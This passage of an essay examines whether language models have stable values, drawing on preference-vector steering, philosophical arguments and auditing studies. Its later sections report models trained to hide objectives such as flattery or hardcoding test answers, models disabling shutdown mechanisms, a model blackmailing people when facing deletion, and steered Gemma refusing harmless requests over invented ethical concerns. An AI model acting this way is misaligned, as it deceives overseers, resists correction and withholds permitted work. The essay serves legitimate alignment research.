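Researchers could refute the general claim by finding a small state they can edit to give a network a new goal, which it then pursues competently in unfamiliar situations. The single activation that redirected the maze network looks like a partial example. But editing it drew the network only to some places, and may have changed a belief about the cheese rather than the goal. The Sokoban network is harder to classify because its goal is encoded in its weights, not its activations.

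Users can give a language model a goal in the prompt. If someone tells a model to leave a maze, the goal is in the input, and the network needs only some way of acting on what it reads. The argument that a network contains no values is harder to make for default preferences, such as Gemma's liking for maths, because no prompt mentions them. These preferences could come from a state that rates tasks, or from thousands of separate habits that together look like a rating. The breadth of Gemma's preference vector is evidence for the first.

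### Minds without a mechanism

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) do not doubt that ChatGPT has values, but they reject the demand for internal evidence of them. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, starting from what anyone can observe. In their view, if you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris.

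The rest follows from ordinary connections between mental states. Something that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Cappelen and Dever don't think this reasoning depends on a theory of what minds are made of. They point out that people are also black boxes, and that we learn much about one another's minds without probing neurons.

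Cappelen and Dever also argue that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar, but who usually produces sentences by shortcuts, such as adapting remembered ones. When the brain is less busy, the module checks some of these sentences and corrects the shortcuts. Someone who examined the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is following the rules. They add that the module needn't be in the head, since a linguist who corrected the speaker from time to time would do just as well.

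By the same reasoning, a network's values could depend on something outside it, such as the critic or the human raters that shaped its training. That seems wrong for values, even if it is right for grammar. An outside standard can determine what counts as a mistake, but a value is supposed to help explain what a system does. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent only for reaching coins, but that is no reason to conclude that it valued coins and ran past them by mistake.

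Cappelen and Dever argue that internal evidence isn't sufficient. They describe a researcher who finds the image that most excites some part of a network and says the image shows a dog's snout. The image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researcher called a snout. Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, you still wouldn't be thinking about Argentina.

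This is a fair warning about naming things by their appearance, but it applies much less to experiments that change a state and check whether the effects fit the proposed meaning. Gilg and colleagues named their preference vector for its behavior in such tests, not its appearance. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such results might support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument.

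Their starting point also helps little when observations conflict. Anyone can observe that Qwen models usually deny having preferences, and also that one of them makes consistent choices between tasks. Inferring goals from a model's answers shows at most that it has some goals, including the goal of answering the question. It doesn't show whether the model cares about honesty or only about seeming honest.

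In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) take a milder position. They agree that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its desires, but still think it is useful. They describe a theory, which Cappelen and Dever borrow from Schroeder, that a system has a desire if it meets enough of eight conditions. These include acting to bring something about, believing it to be good, and paying attention to information about it. Researchers could test some of these conditions by changing a model's circumstances and watching what it does.

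Their best argument comes from research on weakly electric fish, which alter their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. In the same way, someone looking for a model's concern for honesty needs to know which situations tempt it to lie.

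This is good advice, and realists can accept all of it. It supports studying behaviour and internal states together, as Gilg and colleagues did when they tested their direction under different instructions and characters. Friedman and Duede are right that a probe fitted in one setting can miss a distinction that appears only in others. A behavioural test carried out in one setting can miss such a distinction too.

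Cappelen and Dever's position would be harder to maintain if readings of a model's internals correctly predicted, before any sign in its behaviour, that it would depart from its apparent goals. Their argument hardly applies to simple learners. A maze network doesn't understand or answer questions, so the chain of inferences has no obvious starting point.

### A single desire to play the game

Frankish accepts a shallow theory because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he concludes that they have almost no desires, though he thinks they do have beliefs. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it answered that he married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then inferred that the bride was there too, and that a fan who wanted to see where Balzac had married should visit the town. Frankish argues that nobody could predict these answers without attributing to ChatGPT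 a belief about where the wedding was. The belief was not very secure, since ChatGPT answered Paris in another trial.

Desires are different, Frankish argues, because the intentional stance attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. People inform, warn and comfort one another because they are social animals who need cooperation. A language model needs nothing, so it has no reason to want to inform anyone. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. The simplest desire that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess.

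Frankish proposes that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would. Replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, though a user can change the rules by asking for fiction or verse. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire. If he is right, a model that says it values honesty does so only because saying it is a suitable move in the game.

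The argument from needs is weak. Frankish says a chess computer has no needs, but he still attributes a desire to it because doing so helps predict its moves. By the same standard, we should attribute further desires wherever they improve prediction. When Gemma has to pick one of two tasks, either choice follows the instruction, so we can't predict its preference for maths and fiction from a desire to play the chat game alone.

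Frankish could answer that training has refined the rules, so that favouring maths and avoiding harmful tasks are part of how a chatbot plays well. He does regard training on human feedback as a way of improving a model's play. But if the rules can include every preference a model turns out to have, then the claim that it only wants to play the game is compatible with any preferences at all, and we could say the same of a person by counting all their preferences as rules.

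A better argument for Frankish's view is that people's words fit into a much larger body of behaviour, which is why we attribute more to them than a love of conversation. But language models now do more than converse. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, though they also note that users set these agents' goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Some evidence also favours Frankish, since models' preferences have shown up more clearly in their advice than in the quality of their work.

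Preferences that affected a model's behaviour when it wasn't playing the game would count against Frankish's account. Claude's coin flips may be an example, because the model was continuing the user's message and still favoured the result that led to a task the Assistant likes. Simple learners fit the account more easily. A chess program's only goal could plausibly be to play chess, although explaining a maze network that pursues both cheese and a corner already seems to require two goals.

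### Preferences that change with the question

The remaining challenge is empirical. If a model's preferences depend on how someone asks about them, there may be nothing stable enough to call a value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences of leading language models were highly unstable across different ways of presenting the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also did not reliably predict its agreement on others.

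Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. It is a problem for realists as well as interpretationists, because an internal state that guides choices under one wording but not another isn't much like a desire. They suggest two replies but don't fully endorse either.

One argument is that each conversation produces a different agent, so the network has no values of its own. A model has the goal of winning when it plays chess, but not when it writes a poem in another conversation. This argument works well for goals that a user sets, but it doesn't explain why Gilg and colleagues got a consistent ranking of tasks from thousands of separate prompts, since there would be no reason to expect unrelated agents to rank tasks the same way.

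The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things in pursuit of it, so unstable answers are evidence of lying. This could explain why a model agrees with users who hold opposite opinions. It is much less plausible when the answer changes because someone reversed the order of two options, since neither order seems likely to make the false answer more pleasing.

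There is a simpler explanation for changes of that kind, which is that the format adds a bias to a preference that stays the same. Suppose a model's utility for maths is 0.5 higher than its utility for essays, and being listed first adds 1 to any option. With a variance of 1 for each option, the Thurstone model gives the probability of choosing maths as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5 + 1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.86$$

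when maths comes first, and

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.36$$

when it comes second. The model seems to prefer maths in one format and essays in the other, but its underlying preference is constant. Averaging the two orders gives 0.61, close to the 0.64 it would show without the bias.

Averaging helps only if the bias is separate from the preference. If the model's ratings depend on different considerations than its choices do, there are two preferences and no obvious reason to call either the real one. People are inconsistent in this way too, but usually not so much that we doubt whether they care about anything.

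Internal evidence could help to distinguish these cases. If a reading for maths stayed the same while the model's answers changed with the format, the instability would lie between the preference and the answer. If the reading changed too, the preference itself would be unstable. Gilg and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. They took readings while models were shown one task at a time, and those readings predicted choices between pairs, so at least some of what the readings measure carries over from one format to another. This challenge barely affects simple learners such as maze networks, which aren't asked questions that could be reworded, although a different maze can still bring out a different goal.

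## Whether looking inside can settle a conflict between words and actions

An internal reading that stays the same while a model's answers change is a sign of a stable preference, but words and actions can also conflict for other reasons. For example, a model might say it values frank feedback and rate its importance at 9 out of 10, but when given 100 weak essays to review, criticise only 20 and praise the rest.

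To find out why, the researcher could look for a state that affects what the model says about frankness and for one that affects its reviews. They could then weaken each state in turn and measure both the rating and the number of essays the model criticises. They could also give the model a list of each essay's flaws, in case it has trouble finding them itself.

### Four patterns behind one conflict

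The results would depend on what produces the conflict:

| What lies behind the conflict | Weaken the state behind its words | Weaken the state behind its praise | List the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for both, plus an obstacle | Rating 3, criticises 5 | No separate state to weaken | Rating 9, criticises 85 |
| Separate states | Rating 3, criticises 20 | Rating 9, criticises 85 | Rating 9, criticises 20 |
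| A driver absent from speech | No such state to weaken | Rating 9, criticises 85 | Rating 9, criticises 20 |
| No stable state | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

If the same internal state drives both what the model says about frankness and how it reviews essays, the model does favour frankness. In that case, it praises weak essays because it lacks the ability to notice their flaws.

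Alternatively, the praise might come from a separate state that tracks how much the writer hopes for it. The model would then have two equally real evaluations, one behind its words and another behind its conduct. Operative values are by definition the states that change choices, so the wish to please would count as one.

The wish to please might also be the only evaluation involved, and the 9 might be a stock answer that nothing else in the model affects. The researcher could then attribute the wish to the model and ignore its statement. This wouldn't show that the model was hiding anything, because the wish might be unable to affect what the model says.

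Finally, weakening a state might change the model's reviews of essays but not of poems, or have the opposite effect when the user writes "thoughts?" instead of "please review this". The model would then have only habits of giving feedback, none general enough to call a value.

### A direction that changes both ratings and choices

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the early 2026 version of the preference-vector work, gives some evidence that a model's choices and stated ratings depend on a shared internal state. Steering along the preference direction changed Gemma's choice probabilities by about 17 percent on borderline tasks. It also moved the model's stated ratings of tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

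In the later version, Gilg and colleagues give examples in which Gemma rated its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10. It answered 0 under strong negative steering and 12 under strong positive steering. Both answers are outside the scale, which suggests that steering this strong partly disrupts the model. Gemma's behavior also didn't simply follow its stated willingness. It refused harmless requests over invented safety concerns when steered negatively, and turned down some work as beneath it when steered positively.

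One direction can therefore affect both words and choices, but it may do so by making the model more positive about everything. Researchers could test this by having the steered model rate something unrelated to its own preferences, such as a city's climate. If that rating rose just as much, the direction would be unlikely to represent a preference. Removing the direction also left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged, so it is unclear how much the model's words or choices normally depend on it.

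### Values that a model states under instruction

Developers can write values into a chat model's instructions, so the model may profess a value only because someone told it to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compared such prompted values with the values models express by default. It used ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, benevolence and conformity.

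For each value, the researchers averaged a model's activations over responses that expressed the value and subtracted the average over responses that didn't. They did this once without instructions and once with instructions such as "You value Stimulation", which gave them a default direction and a prompted direction. The two overlapped, so the researchers also removed the shared part from each. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four directions and measured how much more strongly it expressed the value. These are averages over the ten values and five languages:

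| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the part shared by both directions removed, the prompted direction kept about 73 percent of its effect on the questionnaire, while the default direction kept 27 percent. The researchers found that the part unique to the prompted direction mainly strengthens instruction following, even in distant tasks such as jailbreaking, where users try to get around a model's safety training. A model's professed values can therefore come partly from the mechanism behind its default values and partly from following instructions.

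The researchers built both directions from text that another language model judged to express a value. The study compares two kinds of words and doesn't show whether either direction would change which tasks a model chooses.

### Reasons that models do not mention

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models give with the reasons that best explain their choices. Models from four families chose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute.

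For example, a model might give efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is one level better on safety and they are otherwise equal, efficacy adds 1.5 to A's score and safety adds 1 to B's. The model should then choose A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62, and efficacy is the main reason for that choice.

The estimated weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the models named the main driver only 61 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the method, because Freedman and Toni identified the main driver from the choice that the weights predicted. When that prediction was wrong, a model that named a reason for its actual choice could hardly match it. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the models named the main driver in about 76 percent of those. But at most three of the four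 attributes can favour any option, so a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would pick the main driver at least a third of the time.

These results suggest that such choices probably have a stable basis. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent task preferences. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model's explanations come from a separate evaluation or whether what actually drives its choices can't affect what it says.

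In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt influences the reasoning of two models even when they don't acknowledge it. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream so that a model's probabilities for a fixed response matched those it would have under a different prompt. The edits indicate where the suggestion may take effect, which researchers can then test by patching. A suggestion is not a value, but the same method could trace how a writer's hope for praise affects a model's review of their work.

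### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test a method for finding hidden values by trying it on a model whose hidden objective they already know. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by unintended means and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors detected it.

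Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours from Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first, the models often confessed when asked directly. The researchers then trained them not to confess, using a separate set of weight changes. So the conflict between words and conduct has a known origin, which is not true of Qwen's denials.

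An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had another model write varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text.

Access to internals helped less, and only with some models. It raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from demonstrations, it made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, it lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

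Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, because they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. This is a reason not to trust a confession just because steering produced it.

Internal evidence did help an agent identify that a model had been trained to oppose AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The features included AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. Varied prompting still worked better, with 15 successes in 16 runs. In another case, the tool found features related to programming competitions, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem.

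Comparing a model with an earlier version may be more effective. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few words of random text, and that these changes reveal the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent using such comparisons identified the subject significantly more accurately than prompting did. They also warn that narrow training may be easier to detect than values that develop more diffusely. OpenAI notes that the internal features that differ most between two models may not cause the behaviour of interest.

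### Reading activations and running experiments

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested directly whether reading activations helps explain behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding error that Gemma seemed to make because of misleading parameter names. They then edited the prompts and reran the models to see which edits changed the behaviour.

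Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would make a difference. Some versions could also read the target model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools. None of these versions did better than the one that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

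Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools might be more useful for more sophisticated ones. The tools only read activations, so the result doesn't count against steering or patching, which change them. For the feedback model, reading "the writer wants praise" in its activations would show that it had represented the writer's hopes, which might be clear from the conversation anyway. To learn whether those hopes caused the praise, the researcher would have to change those activations or edit the prompt.

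### Mistakes that look like motives

*Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model did something that its developers clearly didn't want. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, where a system knows that it is violating the user's intent, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realising it. The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which further investigation suggested a benign explanation.

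In one case, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They stopped when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by building known answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

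The conflict in the shutdown case seems to have come from confusion about the instructions. Not all ten cases are as reassuring. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs when facing deletion. Removing an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its goals reduced this to 18 percent, so the instruction doesn't explain all of the blackmail.

Model forensics relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning and making small changes to its prompt, but researchers can combine these methods with steering. Gilg and colleagues paired each troubling prompt with a nearly identical harmless one, a technique they borrowed from Singh and colleagues' 2026 forensics work. One troubling prompt was a request for help with an email in which a finance chief tipped off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. The harmless version replaced the tip with a routine detail.

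Without steering, Gemma never raised ethical concerns about the harmless twins. When Gilg and colleagues steered it in the negative direction on the words describing the routine detail, it invented ethical problems 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they steered a neutral passage of similar length. The preference vector can therefore affect how Gemma judges a particular part of a request, not just how it responds overall.

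*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also considers that a model might be "split-brained", with one circuit driving a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. That would be a clear case of separate states. The post largely avoids the question of which state is the real motive by defining motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. An instrumentalist could accept that definition, but a realist would find it incomplete.

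### The circularity objection

Critics can object that internal readings provide no independent evidence about a conflict between a model's words and actions. A probe will tend to agree with whatever it was fitted to, whether the model's statements or its choices, so using it to decide between them assumes the answer.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers must know the right answers before they can fit a probe. To fit one for goals, they would need independent information about the network's goals, comparable to the board state in Othello.

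The objection is correct about a single probe fitted to a single kind of behaviour. But a measurement can at first rely on a source of evidence and later correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. They now trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in iced water, because different thermometers agreed and people could use the readings to make successful predictions.

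Accurate predictions could also justify trusting a preference probe. Gilg and colleagues repeated their analysis five times, leaving out one of their task collections each time. The new utilities had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the original ones, and the new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original, so the probe doesn't depend heavily on any one collection. But its predictions are still checked against the model's choices, so their success would justify trusting the probe over a few unrepresentative choices, not over the model's choices in general.

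Agreement between two probes, one fitted to the model's choices and the other to its statements, would be more informative. Probes fitted to every subject would probably give different results wherever the model's words and actions conflicted, so it would be better to leave out the disputed subject. For the feedback model, the researcher could fit both probes only to subjects on which its words and choices agree, such as maths and cooking, and then apply them to its reviews of weak essays. If both probes scored praise above criticism, even the one fitted to statements would contradict what the model said about frankness, which would be good evidence that this particular statement was misleading.

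Such agreement has some precedent. Lu and colleagues derived their valence-assent axis from stated judgements, and Gilg and colleagues note that it controls choices in several kinds of task. However, two probes could agree because both detect general positivity.

Intervening on a model's internal state shows which behaviours that state affects, whatever data researchers used to find it. But making a statement is also a behaviour, so if one state changes what a model says and another changes what it chooses, further interventions won't show which state should be called a value.

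Planted objectives come closest to providing the correct answers that probes need. But researchers know only what they trained the model to do, which may differ from what it learned. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching coins but learned to run to the right. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models showed the planted behaviours, but that check relies on conduct again. The average success rate across their tools ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest. A method that finds one planted objective may therefore miss others, as well as values that arise in ordinary training.

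Another option is to make models' statements more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including at judging whether a hint had influenced their answers, a task the training hadn't covered. But the training rewarded predictions that matched the models' own behaviour, so their statements could no longer serve as an independent check on it.

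### Logging what a system wants and believes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme called *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It also requires more than knowing that a system represents a war, since the system could believe that a war has started or have the goal of starting one.

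His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a program that records a system's most important attitudes over time. A log for the feedback model might include:

- Judgement (probability 0.9): this essay is weak.
- Goal: the writer feels encouraged.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): praise will encourage the writer.
- Action: praise the essay.

This would support the view that the model praises weak essays to please their writers. If the log instead contained a goal of giving frank feedback and a judgement that the essay was good, the model would have failed to notice the flaws. Chalmers also suggests recording which attitudes lead to others. That record would help if the model had both goals. By comparison, Gemma's preference vector measures how much the model favours a task, but doesn't show what it favours about the task.

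Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Chalmers points out that probes can find only what researchers think to look for, and mostly detect belief-like states. Sparse autoencoders can reveal features that nobody anticipated, but these are usually concepts rather than complete thoughts. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by detecting names and countries separately and then matching them to recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences and may mention goals, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete.

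Thought logging would also need a better theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. Chalmers thinks this meaning likely depends on both the information the state carries and how the system uses it. For desires, he describes a standard principle about use that matches Stalnaker's version of the action-based theory. If the theory includes this principle, what a system wants would not be completely independent of what it does, even with a perfect log. Chalmers expects the thought-logging programme to take decades.

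### Conflicts that experiments could settle now

For many conflicts between a model's words and actions, researchers can already test whether an obstacle is the cause, often without looking inside the model. They can clarify an instruction, supply missing information or make the task easier, then see whether the model does what it said it would. They should usually try this first, because it takes little effort and many alarming cases have turned out to involve confusion.

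In an open model that responds to steering, such as Gemma, a mediation test could also show whether a consideration the model did not mention influenced its choice through a particular internal state. If the state changed the model's choices but its explanation stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong about those choices.

Researchers should be able to test Qwen's denials in the same way. They could find whatever makes Qwen deny having preferences, suppress it, and check both what Qwen says and which tasks it chooses. If the denials disappeared but the choices stayed the same, the denials would be poor evidence that Qwen's choices don't depend on an internal evaluation. Showing that they do would require an intervention that reliably changed the choices, and attempts so far have failed.

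If a model's words and actions come from separate internal states, researchers have to decide what counts as a value. When a smoker says he values his health, some people think his smoking shows what he really values, while others give more weight to what he endorses on reflection. The first group would attribute a wish to please to the feedback model. The second might favour the state behind its words, especially if the model became more critical when told that it was praising weak essays. A researcher could test whether it did, but the result would matter only to people who already thought reflection was relevant.

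How stable a state must be to count as a value is also partly a decision. Experiments can measure how easily an instruction changes Gemma's preferences, but they can't determine whether preferences that change so easily are values.
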